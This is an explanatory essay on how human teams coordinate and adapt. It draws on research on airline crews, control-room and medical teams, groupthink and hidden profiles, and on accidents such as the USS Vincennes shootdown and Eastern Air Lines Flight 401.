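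Some hospitals set up dedicated teams so that staff get used to working together. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, linked such teams to lower mortality and better communication, but found no significant difference in readmissions or length of stay and inconsistent results for complications. Even the mortality result is doubtful, because the review describes it as a fall over time. Bypass mortality in Pennsylvania dropped by 38% in ten years, usually credited to learning and new technology. A hospital that set up a dedicated team in those years would probably have seen an improvement anyway. *Operating room organization and surgical performance*, a later review with a wider scope, describes the available literature as scarce and of poor quality.

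### How airlines manage without familiarity

Airlines routinely put strangers in the same cockpit. According to Boss and colleagues, US carriers had 747 accidents in more than 139 million departures between 1991 and 2010, or about one in 186,000. Even if a first flight together is several times as risky as a later one, its risk is still very small.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Report on Flight Crewmember Pairing and Crew Resource Management Techniques* (2011) describes the rules for pairing two pilots. At least one must have 75 hours of airline flying on that type of aircraft, and in certain situations the captain must make the take-offs and landings if the first officer has fewer than 100. These rules cover the pilots' experience with the aircraft but not whether they have flown together before.

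Standard procedures help pilots who haven't met work together by attaching expectations to the job instead of the person. On each flight, one pilot flies while the other runs the checklists, watches the instruments, calls out set points such as 1,000 feet above the airfield, and challenges errors. The flying pilot doesn't need to know a colleague's habits to expect a call, and can treat a missing one as a warning. In mental model terms, the procedures give every pilot at an airline similar taskwork and teamwork models before they meet.

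Crew resource management (CRM) is training in the parts of teamwork that a checklist can't cover, such as dividing work, passing on information and questioning a decision. It grew out of a NASA workshop in 1979. The psychologist Robert Helmreich recalls a simulator study reported there, in which experienced Boeing 747 crews who communicated and coordinated poorly made many errors, including miscalculating the landing weight by 100,000 pounds. KLM, United Airlines and Ansett were among the first to adopt the training.

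US airlines are no longer allowed to use pilots, flight attendants or dispatchers who haven't completed such training. The carriers in the FAA's report also recommend a common vocabulary for all staff, so that two people who have never met can coordinate with one word. For example, everyone who hears "altercation" should know how serious a disturbance in the cabin is and what they each have to do about it.

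Crews practise CRM together on simulator flights that include faults and emergencies. The Safety Board proposed that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate mistake, so that the other would have to notice it and speak up. This training aims to give pilots some experience of correcting a captain and finding that it goes well, which they might otherwise get from working together.

It is hard to establish how much of the airlines' safety record CRM explains. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) note that people had often asked whether CRM training works. Accidents are so rare that trained and untrained crews are hard to compare, and aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same years. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. It attributed about 30% partly to the pilots, and judged that in at least a third of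 those the pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly. Without knowing how often crews misapply CRM on flights that land safely, we can't tell how many accidents better use of it would have prevented.

### Where procedures stop helping

The 37 accidents the Safety Board reviewed suggest that standard procedures leave tactical errors uncaught more often than procedural ones. The Board found that crewmates failed to challenge 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as a missed checklist item, and 28 of 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing a bad approach. Part of the gap may come from hindsight, since investigators look hardest at the decisions that led to the crash, but the Board's explanation is plausible. A missed checklist item is plainly an error, and pointing it out is unlikely to offend anyone. When a captain fails to abandon an approach, there is no exact moment at which the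 first officer should object, and the objection may sound like a challenge to the captain's authority.

Common procedures best replace familiarity between teammates when the task is predictable, everyone has trained to the same standard, and team members can recognise departures from it. Familiarity probably helps more when the work depends on personal technique, as in surgery, or when a junior member has to question a judgement that no rule covers.

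Many teams can't choose to work with familiar colleagues. *Variation of in-hospital trauma team staffing* describes a hospital where each of the 32 trauma teams studied had a different line-up, drawn from 101 people, with about two-thirds of the members changing from one patient to the next. That hospital couldn't keep the same people together for every emergency, so its teams have to rely mostly on common training.

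There is little evidence that crews who know each other do better in an unfamiliar emergency, where procedures help less. Niler and colleagues found that team cognition predicted performance about equally well regardless of how long a team had been together. In one experiment, reshuffled crews adapted better than intact ones.

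## How teams adapt when routines stop working

Pilots who have never met can fly an airliner together because standard procedures cover most of what happens on a flight. When something unforeseen happens, following a procedure well may not help. In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise. Adaptive experts understand why a procedure works, so they can change it or invent another when its conditions no longer hold. In routine conditions, an observer may not be able to tell them from routine experts.

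Members of a team of adaptive experts may each come up with a sensible new response, but those responses may not fit together. *An Integrative Model of Team Adaptation* (LePine, 1998) describes a team routine as a chain of habits in which one member's action triggers the next member's, with little thought from anyone. This makes routines efficient but hard to change, because a member who wants to do something differently has to get the others to change as well.

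### From noticing a change to learning from it

*Understanding team adaptation*, which Burke and four colleagues published in 2006, describes adaptation as a cycle. Team members notice a cue, interpret it, form a plan, carry it out and learn from the result. What they learn changes the mental models they bring to the next cue.

A shared mental model can help a team at each step, or hinder it if the model is outdated. The table shows this with an invented example of a fire crew that has just sprayed water on burning magnesium.

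| Step | How a shared model helps | How an outdated one hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cue | Everyone knows how a fire normally reacts to water, so the flare-up stands out | Everyone expects some flashes, so nobody mentions them |
| Give it a meaning | One shouted word is enough for the others to see the danger | All of them assume that fuel is leaking |
| Form a plan | The crew knows who can fetch dry sand and who can clear the area | The crew decides to use more water |
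| Carry it out | The pump operator cuts the supply before anyone asks | The operator follows the drill and raises the pressure |
| Learn | Members compare the result with what they all expected | The crew blames low pressure and trains with bigger hoses |

Both columns result from shared expectations, because people who expect the same things also tend to overlook the same things. A crew member with a different model might find the flashes odd, but the crew would then take longer to agree on what they meant. Medical teams that settle on a wrong diagnosis make their mistake at the second step.

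According to *Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, a team whose mental model no longer fits the task also has to shift between explicit coordination, in which members talk, and implicit coordination, in which they don't. Explicit coordination works better while members are reconsidering what to do, and implicit coordination while they are acting. The paper offers a theory but no data of its own, and a crew in a burning building may have to reconsider and act at the same time.

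### A message that stops arriving

LePine (2005), in *Adaptation of Teams in Response to Unforeseen Change*, tested what teams do when a routine fails in the middle of a task. Students in 64 three-person teams, each with an Alpha, a Bravo and a Charlie, judged how threatening a series of aircraft were. Charlie needed to know how fast each aircraft was climbing or descending, which Bravo measured and sent over the computer network.

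From the 44th of 83 decisions, some of Bravo's messages failed to reach Charlie, and after the 63rd none arrived. Bravo could still select "transmit", so Charlie had to tell someone that the figures were missing. Bravo and Charlie couldn't write to each other, so the best solution was for Bravo to send the figure to Alpha, who could then type it to Charlie.

When the link had failed completely, a team had an estimated 28% chance of using this detour. Ten decisions later, only about half the teams were using it. The increase had levelled off by the end of the experiment, although the students had already used everything the detour required during training.

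A team's performance before the failure did not significantly predict how often it used the detour (a correlation of 0.14). Members' average score on a test of general ability was a better predictor (0.42). LePine also gave some teams a difficult target score and others an easy one. Teams with difficult targets were especially unlikely to adapt if their members cared a lot about looking competent, and especially likely to if their members liked learning new things. He suggests that a difficult target draws attention to the score and away from finding a new way of working.

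In *Team adaptation and postchange performance* (2003), LePine studied 73 teams in which the same link failed abruptly. Members' ability and personality did not explain differences in performance before the failure. Afterwards, teams performed better if their members scored higher on ability, striving for achievement and openness to experience, and lower on dependability. These traits helped because the teams rearranged their roles more effectively. Dependable people are careful and orderly, so they may keep doing their own job properly even after it stops helping the others.

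In LePine's 1998 dissertation, which covered 141 teams, teams adapted more easily to sudden failures than to gradual ones. If a message goes missing now and then, members can put it down to bad luck and will usually carry on, but a link that fails all at once is much harder to explain away. The 73 and 64 teams in the later articles probably come from these 141, since they had the same task and the same two kinds of failure. If so, the three works describe one large experiment and don't confirm each other.

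The 2005 experiment did not measure shared mental models, but it shows why a change can be hard for a team to notice. Only Charlie had direct evidence that the link was down. Bravo could keep anticipating Charlie's needs perfectly, in the Navy's sense, by sending every figure without being asked, while Charlie received nothing.

### Crews in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear power plants train their control-room crews thoroughly and give them procedures for most problems. Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004), in *Effects of Adaptive Behaviors and Shared Mental Models on Control Crew Performance*, studied 14 such crews as they monitored the plant and dealt with routine and nonroutine problems.

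Better and worse crews behaved similarly during monitoring and routine work. In nonroutine situations, they differed significantly in how they collected information, what they did to develop a shared mental model, and how members interacted while doing so. The tank platoon experiment found a similar contrast between routine and novel missions, but its participants were students, so this evidence from professionals is useful.

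A manager who watches a crew on a quiet shift therefore can't learn much about how it would handle an unfamiliar fault. LePine found something similar with students, whose performance before the failure didn't predict who would find the detour. However, the crew study included only 14 crews, and it can't show that a crew did well because of how it built its model. As with the Norwegian trauma teams, the good performance may have come first.

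Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009) studied how crews talk during a crisis. According to Psych Safety's summary, *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises*, the study covered 14 control-room crews, possibly the same ones, with 61 licensed operators. The researchers coded the first 15 minutes of a simulated crisis in an exact replica of each crew's control room and used software to find recurring sequences of behaviour. The better crews had fewer of these patterns than the average crews, and their patterns were shorter, involved fewer people and contained less back-and-forth.

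This is consistent with the Navy's finding that the best teams talked more, because a crew can talk a lot without repeating the same exchange. Long patterns may slow a crew down when the situation changes before the crew completes them. The average crews may also have got into more trouble and repeated themselves because their first attempts hadn't worked.

### Replacing an old model

After a change, how far team members revise what they know may matter more than what they knew beforehand. *Mental model updating and team adaptation* (2013), by Uitdewilligen, Waller and Pitariu, reports a laboratory experiment in which teams performed better after a change in the task if their members updated their mental models more. New patterns of interaction accounted for this link, which suggests that revised models help when members start to work together differently.

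The researchers found no evidence that teams whose models were more similar or more accurate at the start updated them more. If so, the scores that modestly predict performance on familiar work don't predict which teams will revise their models. But a null result from a laboratory study of teams is weak evidence, as it was in the early cross-training experiments.

Similarity was more useful in a later experiment by Uitdewilligen and two colleagues, *Fluid and stable*. Over three days, 41 teams of three worked through nine scenarios of a firefighting simulation, and the task changed in the fourth and seventh. The researchers again used software to find repeated patterns, this time in members' actions. Teams developed more patterns as they gained experience, particularly if their members had similar taskwork models. Teams with similar models also cut back their patterns more sharply after a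 change.

Teams with similar mental models had more patterns to lose, so any disruption might have produced a larger drop. The larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these teams abandon their routines more readily. To adapt, a team that abandons an old routine also has to find one that works.

Members may also have reasons to keep what they learn to themselves. *Meeting the challenge of workplace change* describes an experiment in which 62 teams of three Chinese university students played a card game under a cooperative or competitive structure. When the task changed, the cooperative teams performed better, and better updating of their shared mental models accounted for the difference. The shared models they had formed earlier no longer predicted performance in the uncertain environment.

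The likely reason is that a member who spots a change first can help the team by announcing it, but can gain an advantage over the others by staying quiet. The card game shows that updating depends on people's incentives as well as on what they can understand. One game can't show how strong the temptation to stay quiet is in workplaces, where people also care about their reputations and have to work with the same colleagues again.

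### Training with disruptions

In perturbation training, instructors deliberately disrupt practice to make teams change how they coordinate. For example, an instructor might block the usual radio channel during an exercise, so that a report has to reach the pilot through someone else. Members then learn a second way to pass on the information, and they may also learn that an alternative usually exists.

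In *Training adaptive teams*, Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared perturbation training with cross-training and procedural training, using teams that controlled a simulated drone. Cross-training relies heavily on shared knowledge, according to ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*. Perturbation training gives the team varied experience of interacting, and procedural training teaches a standard way of handling each situation.

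Teams that had trained with disruptions performed better under novel conditions than teams with procedural training, according to David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) in *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*. Gorman and his co-authors argue that teams can transfer this experience to new real-world situations, though they tested this in the simulator where the teams had trained.

*Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007) describes what is probably the same experiment in more detail. Three-person crews either followed a rigid process for coordinating, had to coordinate in different ways because of disruptions, or received cross-training. The researchers tested them during training and again eight to eleven weeks later. Crews trained with disruptions performed significantly better under high workload, while those trained with the rigid process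 performed significantly worse in one of the later missions.

The delay makes the results more convincing, because many kinds of training appear to work when teams are tested the same day. But the results don't show an advantage in every situation, since there was an advantage under high workload and a disadvantage in one mission. A team that will only face standard situations may still do best to practise the standard procedure.

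Cross-training builds shared mental models by teaching team members what their colleagues need, usually on the assumption that the normal arrangement will hold. When a disruption breaks that arrangement, members have to find out what their colleagues need without it. What they learn this way may be harder to put into words, and a test of facts about other people's roles could easily miss it.

### Why changed crews handled roadblocks better

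*Team coordination dynamics* (2010) describes an experiment in which three-person drone crews returned for a second session, some with the same members and others with a new mix. The researchers then introduced "roadblocks", or novel changes in the task environment. The mixed crews adapted better than the intact ones.

To explain this, the researchers tracked how coordination fluctuated from moment to moment. The mixed crews had more stable coordination, and more stable crews overcame more roadblocks. Stability here refers to how a coordination pattern responds to disturbance, so a stable crew can still vary what it does. The mixed crews tried different solutions without having to correct themselves, while the intact crews seem to have had more trouble leaving the pattern they knew.

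Members of a mixed crew had learned the task with one set of colleagues and then had to fit in with another. One new colleague might send information early and another only on request, so each member had practised adjusting before the first roadblock appeared. Intact crews had one way of working and little reason to look for others. On this account, changing crews works much like training with disruptions, because new teammates disrupt a member's routine.

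The result seems to conflict with NASA's finding that airline crews did better when they had recently flown together. Both can be true if familiarity is harmful only when teammates have never worked with anyone else. Airline pilots regularly change partners, so a few days with one colleague add to their experience with many others. The students in intact drone crews had worked only with each other.

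The drone result warrants caution. A more traditional analysis showed no difference between the two kinds of crew, so the finding depends on the newer method. Everyone in the mixed crews had also completed a full simulator session. An organisation that replaced experienced staff with beginners would get the change of colleagues without the prior practice.

### Order and disorder in resuscitation teams

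David and colleagues tried to measure when a team switches from one pattern of coordination to another. They studied nine four-person teams of first-year master's students in technical medicine, who spent eight weeks learning to resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest. Each team had a leader, a medication nurse and two people giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. The researchers compared the first practice round with the final assessment.

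The researchers coded everything members said into 14 kinds of behaviour, such as giving an instruction or acknowledging a message, and noted whether the leader or someone else had spoken, which made 28 possible codes. They then calculated the entropy of short stretches of talk, which measures how mixed the codes are. The formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of messages with a given code and Σ means summing over all the codes. The table shows the result for eight messages in a row, using natural logarithms.

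| Eight messages | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All of one kind | 0 |
| Four each of two kinds | 0.69 |
| Two each of four kinds | 1.39 |
| Eight different kinds | 2.08 |

David and colleagues measured entropy over stretches of 26 messages before training and 21 after, moving the stretch forward one message at a time to get a curve for the whole session. They treated each peak as a point where the team was changing how it coordinated. They counted long, low-entropy intervals between peaks as orderly phases and short intervals as disorderly ones.

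Instructors gave higher ratings to teams with more peaks relative to the length of the session. This share explained 46% of the variance in ratings before training and 49% after. Time spent in orderly phases had no significant relationship with ratings before training, but explained 58% of the variance afterwards. (The article repeats some test statistics from the first analysis in the second, but the 58% is consistent with its p-value of 0.017.) David and colleagues conclude that good teams change their coordination often and then settle again quickly.

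These percentages are very imprecise because they come from only nine teams. A figure of 49% corresponds to a correlation of 0.70, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.93. The measure also doesn't account for the order of messages within a stretch. A team that repeated eight kinds of message in a fixed order, as in a checklist, would score as high on disorder as a team that produced the same eight at random.

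In the weaker teams, acknowledgements fell from 17% of behaviours in orderly phases to 3% in disorderly ones, and instructions fell below 5%. The stronger teams kept using both, and spoke up and monitored each other more. Some habits, such as confirming that a message was heard, may therefore help a team most when its other habits have stopped working.

The scenarios included surprises, such as a sudden influx of information about the patient, but the course had prepared the students for cardiac arrest. David and colleagues describe this as normal work and point out that the training was not designed to teach teams to change their coordination. The study can't show how these students would respond to an emergency outside the course.

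### Practising for events nobody has rehearsed

Evidence is mixed on whether a team that has adapted once finds it easier the next time, as it should if adapting were a general skill. *Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (Georganta, Stracke and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 144 teams, in which teams with experience of adapting did no better than teams without it. Going through the steps of adaptation also did not always lead to high performance. Georganta's doctoral thesis, however, had reported that previous exposure helped the adaptation process and shortened the time teams needed to make decisions on a novel task.

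The 2022 result seriously weakens the claim that experiencing any disruption prepares a team for any other. It is weaker evidence against perturbation training, because that training makes members coordinate in different ways while they are still learning the task. Georganta and colleagues suggest that working together under routine conditions may also give teams what they need to adapt, which would explain why their two groups did equally well.

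The kind of change probably matters too. The meta-analysis *Team Adaptation in Context* (2017) argues that different processes help teams adapt to different changes, and *A Stimulus-Based Model of the Team Adaptation Process* (2024) criticises most researchers for treating different demands as the same. LePine's teams had to send a known figure by a new route. A crew with a new member has to learn how that person works, and the crew at the magnesium fire lacks a fact about chemistry. Practice with one of these problems may not help much with the others.

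On this evidence, a team should learn its basic procedures and then practise with disruptions that vary between exercises. An instructor could block a channel one week and swap two members the next. Some faults should develop slowly and be visible to only one person, because LePine's teams found gradual failures harder to handle. It also seems wise to judge these exercises by whether members noticed the change and told each other, since a difficult target score can discourage people who want to look competent from trying anything new.

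Members also need time to discuss what changed. *Getting the Knack for Team-Improvised Adaptation*, which reports two experiments with 121 teams, recommends that teams in unpredictable environments reflect together during and between tasks and develop a shared understanding of each task's main elements. David and colleagues suggest encouraging exploration early in training and more order later, but nine teams are too few to establish when the disruptions should begin.

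Most of this advice comes from studies of students in simulators. The experimenters chose every surprise in advance, so each had a solution the team could find, which may not be true of a real event. Practice in coordinating also can't supply missing facts. A fire crew that had done all of this practice still wouldn't know that water makes burning magnesium worse, though it might stop spraying sooner and ask someone who does.

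## When a team shares the wrong picture

A team stops to ask for help only if a member doubts what it is doing. Suppose a person is inside a burning house. If the fire crew disagrees about whether the house is empty, someone will probably go and look. If the whole crew believes it is empty, they will move on to protecting the house next door, and the better they coordinate, the sooner they will move on.

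Agreement can also seem like stronger evidence than it is, because a leader who hears four matching reports can't tell from them whether each person checked separately. Suppose each of four people has a 10% chance of misreading a display. If they read it separately, the chance that all four get it wrong is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If one person reads it and the other three repeat what they heard, the chance is still 1 in 10.

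### Testing whether accuracy matters

If sharing a model helps only when the model is right, similarity should predict performance better in teams with accurate models. Researchers test this by adding the product of the two scores to a regression:

performance = *a* + *b* × similarity + *c* × accuracy + *d* × (similarity × accuracy)

A positive *d* means that similarity helps more as accuracy rises.

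In *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (2005), Mathieu and colleagues studied 70 student teams on a flight simulator. They rated the quality of each team's mental models by comparing them with those of several experts. The similarity of teammates' teamwork models did not predict performance on its own, but the product of similarity and quality did. Teams performed best when they shared high-quality teamwork models.

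Lim and Klein expected the same result in their 71 army teams, but adding the product explained no further variance in performance for either taskwork or teamwork models. This surprised them, and they note that such interactions are hard to detect and that their sample gave them limited statistical power.

Their estimates are too imprecise for the null result to rule out much. For a team of average taskwork accuracy, performance rises by about a third of a point for each 0.04 of similarity. For a team one standard deviation more accurate, the 95% confidence interval for *d* is consistent with a gain of about 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the added accuracy could nearly halve the benefit of similarity or nearly double it. The range is even wider for teamwork models, where the student experiment found the interaction.

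The army sample also included few teams that shared a wrong picture. Similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.57 for taskwork models, so teams that agreed more tended to be more accurate.

Even a clear interaction would not show whether a shared false model is harmful or merely useless. A better experiment would give every participant the same number of false facts. In half the teams, all members would get the same false facts, and in the other half, each member would get different ones. Average accuracy would then be equal, so any difference in how soon teams noticed their mistakes would come from whether members had the same false facts.

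### The airliner that seemed to descend

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had been climbing since take-off, but the crew told Captain William Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The attack prompted the Navy's TADMUS research. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data, second by second.

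The first mistake concerned an identification signal. Aircraft answer a ship's electronic query with a code, and Mode II codes are military. The operator who identified aircraft left his query pointing at the Iranian airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off from it. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and he announced a possible F-14. From then on, several people had reason to doubt the announcement.

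| Person | Belief | Contradicting cue | Why it had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | It is an F-14 | The airliner sent only a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use | Iranian military aircraft used that type too |
| Tactical information coordinator | The F-14 is descending | His own display showed a climb | Stress and expectation may have distorted what he read |
| Senior air-defence officer | The same | The display in front of him | He trusted the coordinator and didn't look |
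| Captain Rogers | The F-14 is about to attack | An officer called out that it might be an airliner | The gunboats held his attention, and later reports supported an attack |

Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the officer's warning. He also let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire. But the large screen he relied on couldn't show altitude, and in the last minute or so he heard that the aircraft was descending. It was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing when he fired. Navy medical experts called the coordinator's error "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people unconsciously make the data fit what they are sure is happening.

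Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, Rogers was getting the same mistaken reading from several people.

The crew's belief also affected the evidence they collected. They addressed some of their radio warnings to an "Iranian fighter", and an airline pilot would have no reason to answer those. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) reports seven warnings on the military distress frequency, three on the international one and none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. The crew then took his silence as a sign of hostility.

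Nobody has fully explained the report of a descent. Investigators suggested that the coordinator confused distance with altitude, or that others mistook the distances he called out for altitudes. Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, blames a track number. The ship first labelled the airliner 4474 and then changed the label to 4131, after which the system gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 data partly support this, since they include an aircraft numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, when it had been about 380.

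The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crowe doubted that it had determined the decision, because the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and hadn't answered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner, but it was one of the few cues that could have given Rogers a reason to wait.

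The false picture also persisted after the attack. Almost ten hours later, the ship's crew was still reporting that the aircraft had been a descending F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the airliner had been diving.

A second US ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and had a better picture. Some of its crew identified the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat. According to Cox, Carlson thought it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the more advanced Vincennes could see more than he could. The 1988 findings record only that he saw no threat, partly because an F-14 could do little to a ship. Carlson's trust in the other ship's equipment had much the same effect as the air-defence officer's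 trust in the coordinator.

### A burnt-out light over the Everglades

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 developed a trivial fault as it approached Miami on 29 December 1972. The green light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that height and began to investigate. The National Transportation Safety Board's 1973 report describes what followed.

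The captain and first officer worked on the light fitting. The flight engineer climbed down into a bay below the cockpit to look at the wheel, and a maintenance specialist on board joined him. Meanwhile, someone probably nudged the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on altitude, and the aircraft began to sink so gently that nobody felt it.

Everyone assumed the aircraft was holding 2,000 feet. The altimeters showed otherwise, but the two pilots were looking at the light. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet, and nobody on the cockpit recording mentions it. An air traffic controller then saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar. He knew the display sometimes briefly showed a wrong figure, so he asked only how things were coming along. The captain, who thought the question was about the light, said they would like to turn back towards the airport.

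Seconds before the crash the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude," and then asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. About 100 of the 176 people on board died. The wheel had been down, but the bulbs that should have shown this had burnt out.

Psychologists call this fixation. A person or team keeps working on one problem or explanation and stops checking the rest of the situation. Each member's job made sense if somebody else was flying the aircraft, and the shared assumption that the autopilot was flying it allowed four people to work on a light bulb.

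### Groupthink and its later tests

Both crews had only minutes, but groups with weeks to deliberate also agree on bad plans. The psychologist Irving Janis explored why in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), where he examined political decisions such as the Kennedy administration's support for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

Janis argued that a cohesive group risks valuing agreement above a realistic look at the alternatives when it is cut off from outside advice, its leader announces a preference early, it has no methodical way to compare options, and it is under stress with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. When this happens, members keep their doubts to themselves, take each other's silence for consent, and put pressure on anyone who objects. The group considers few options and makes no plan for failure.

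Janis knew how each decision had turned out when he chose his cases, and it is easy to find signs of a bad discussion behind a plan that failed. To be more systematic, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had coders sort 100 statements by how well each one described the groups in historical accounts. The results broadly matched Janis's division between groupthink and careful decisions. Faults in a group's structure and procedures, such as a leader who pushed one option, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not. This test has the same hindsight problem, because the historians also knew the outcomes.

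Experiments also cast doubt on the idea that cohesion is the main danger. In Leana's (1985) experiment, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer options, but members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of other groups. Turner, Pratkanis and two colleagues (1992) did find that cohesive groups made poor decisions when something threatened the group's image. Giving those groups an excuse for possible failure improved their decisions, which suggests that members had been protecting the group's reputation. In their 1998 review of 25 years of research, Turner and Pratkanis found little support for groupthink theory as a whole.

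The theory's points about leaders and procedures are worth keeping. A leader who wants to hear objections should probably speak last, but does not need to make the group less friendly. The theory explains the Vincennes incident poorly, since the crew had no time to deliberate and one officer did speak up.

### What only one member knows

A group can reach the wrong answer even if nobody suppresses a doubt. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked four-person student groups to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters gave some facts to everyone and divided most of the best candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter did. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see the right answer only by combining what they each know.

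Suppose three firefighters must choose between two staircases. All three know the same two reasons to use the north stairs, and each knows a different reason to use the south stairs. Each firefighter therefore counts two reasons for north and one for south, although together they have three reasons for south.

Discussion may not reveal this, even if nobody is hiding anything or trying to please the leader. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. To count more reasons for south than for north, a firefighter has to hear from both colleagues, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

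Real groups show the same bias. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) cites meta-analyses in which groups discussed common information more than unique information by two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Information sharing correlated with performance at 0.42 overall and at 0.50 when teams needed to combine what individual members knew.

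The experimenters design these tasks so that common knowledge misleads. Outside the laboratory, what everyone knows is often right, and a team that stopped to collect every private fact would be slow. But the problem should be worse in novel situations, where one person may be the first to see something the others have no reason to expect. Grote and Kozlowski also cite results from *Team Adaptation in Context* that point this way. Team adaptation correlated at only 0.13 with shared mental models, but at 0.30 with transactive memory.

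### Getting someone to disagree

One of Janis's remedies was to assign a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared several versions of this role with a sincere dissenter, who led groups to produce more and better solutions. People can discount an assigned critic's arguments as part of the job, and the critic can stop once the job is done.

Sincere disagreement helps even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hidden-profile hiring task. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. When members began with different preferences, groups found that candidate more often, even when every preference was wrong, mainly because they discussed the information more intensively.

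An assigned critic is still better than none. Schwenk (1990) found in a meta-analysis that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. A leader can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but can bring out existing disagreements by having members write down their views before the discussion gives them a chance to conform.

Another approach is a "premortem", a method that the psychologist Gary Klein promoted, in which members assume that the plan has already failed and each write down why. A 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but it could not show whether the reasons were right. Klein (2007) therefore overstates the evidence when he cites the study for the claim that such an exercise makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes.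 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but they did not test whether the plans improved. A premortem seems worth doing even on weak evidence, because it takes little effort and gives everyone permission to voice a doubt.

Neither method helps much once a crew is fixated, because its members don't know they need it. Someone who arrives later may notice what they have missed. Woods (1984) analysed 99 simulated emergencies in nuclear control rooms. The crews caught about half of their own slips in carrying out actions, but never noticed when they had misdiagnosed the state of the plant. Only people who came to the problem fresh caught those errors. The study didn't test the effect of adding a newcomer, so it can't show how often one would help, or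 how often one would waste time by questioning a correct diagnosis.

Flight 401 and the Vincennes each had an outside observer, but neither observer prevented the disaster. Carlson kept his assessment to himself, and the controller in Miami asked a question that the captain could answer without looking at an altimeter. If the controller had asked whether the crew meant to be at 900 feet, someone would have had to check the altimeter.

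## Coordination among several teams with separate goals

Many emergencies need several teams, but most research on shared mental models looks at one team at a time. The frigate Sides and the cruiser Vincennes, for example, belonged to the same navy and tracked the same airliner, but the accurate judgement on the Sides did not affect what the Vincennes did.

In 2001, the organisational psychologists Mathieu, Marks and Zaccaro introduced the term "multiteam system" for two or more teams that pursue their own goals and depend on each other to reach at least one common goal.

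### Three teams around one patient

Suppose a car hits a cyclist, who starts to bleed internally. The ambulance crew has to keep her alive until she reaches the hospital, the emergency department has to find the bleeding, and the surgical team has to stop it. Researchers call these the teams' proximal goals. All three serve the distal goal of saving her life, and the proximal and distal goals together form a goal hierarchy.

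*Teamwork in Multiteam Systems* (Marks, DeChurch and colleagues, 2005) stresses that teams belong to the same system because they depend on each other, regardless of who employs them. The ambulance service and the hospital can therefore be part of one system even if they are separate organisations. The system differs from one large team because the members of each team depend on each other more than on anyone outside it.

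Every team in such a system can do well by its own standards while the system as a whole fails. An ambulance crew that wants to be free for the next call may hand the cyclist over in thirty seconds and forget to mention that she takes a blood thinner. The crew will have excellent response times, but the surgeon will only learn about the blood thinner during the operation.

*Mind the gap* (Murase, Carter and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a flight simulator. Two teams have to clear four areas of a battlefield, but one can destroy only aircraft and the other only ground targets. If the first team clears the aircraft from areas 1 and 2 and the second clears the ground targets from areas 3 and 4, each has destroyed half of its targets, but no area is safe. If both teams work on areas 1 and 2 instead, the same amount of shooting makes those two areas safe.

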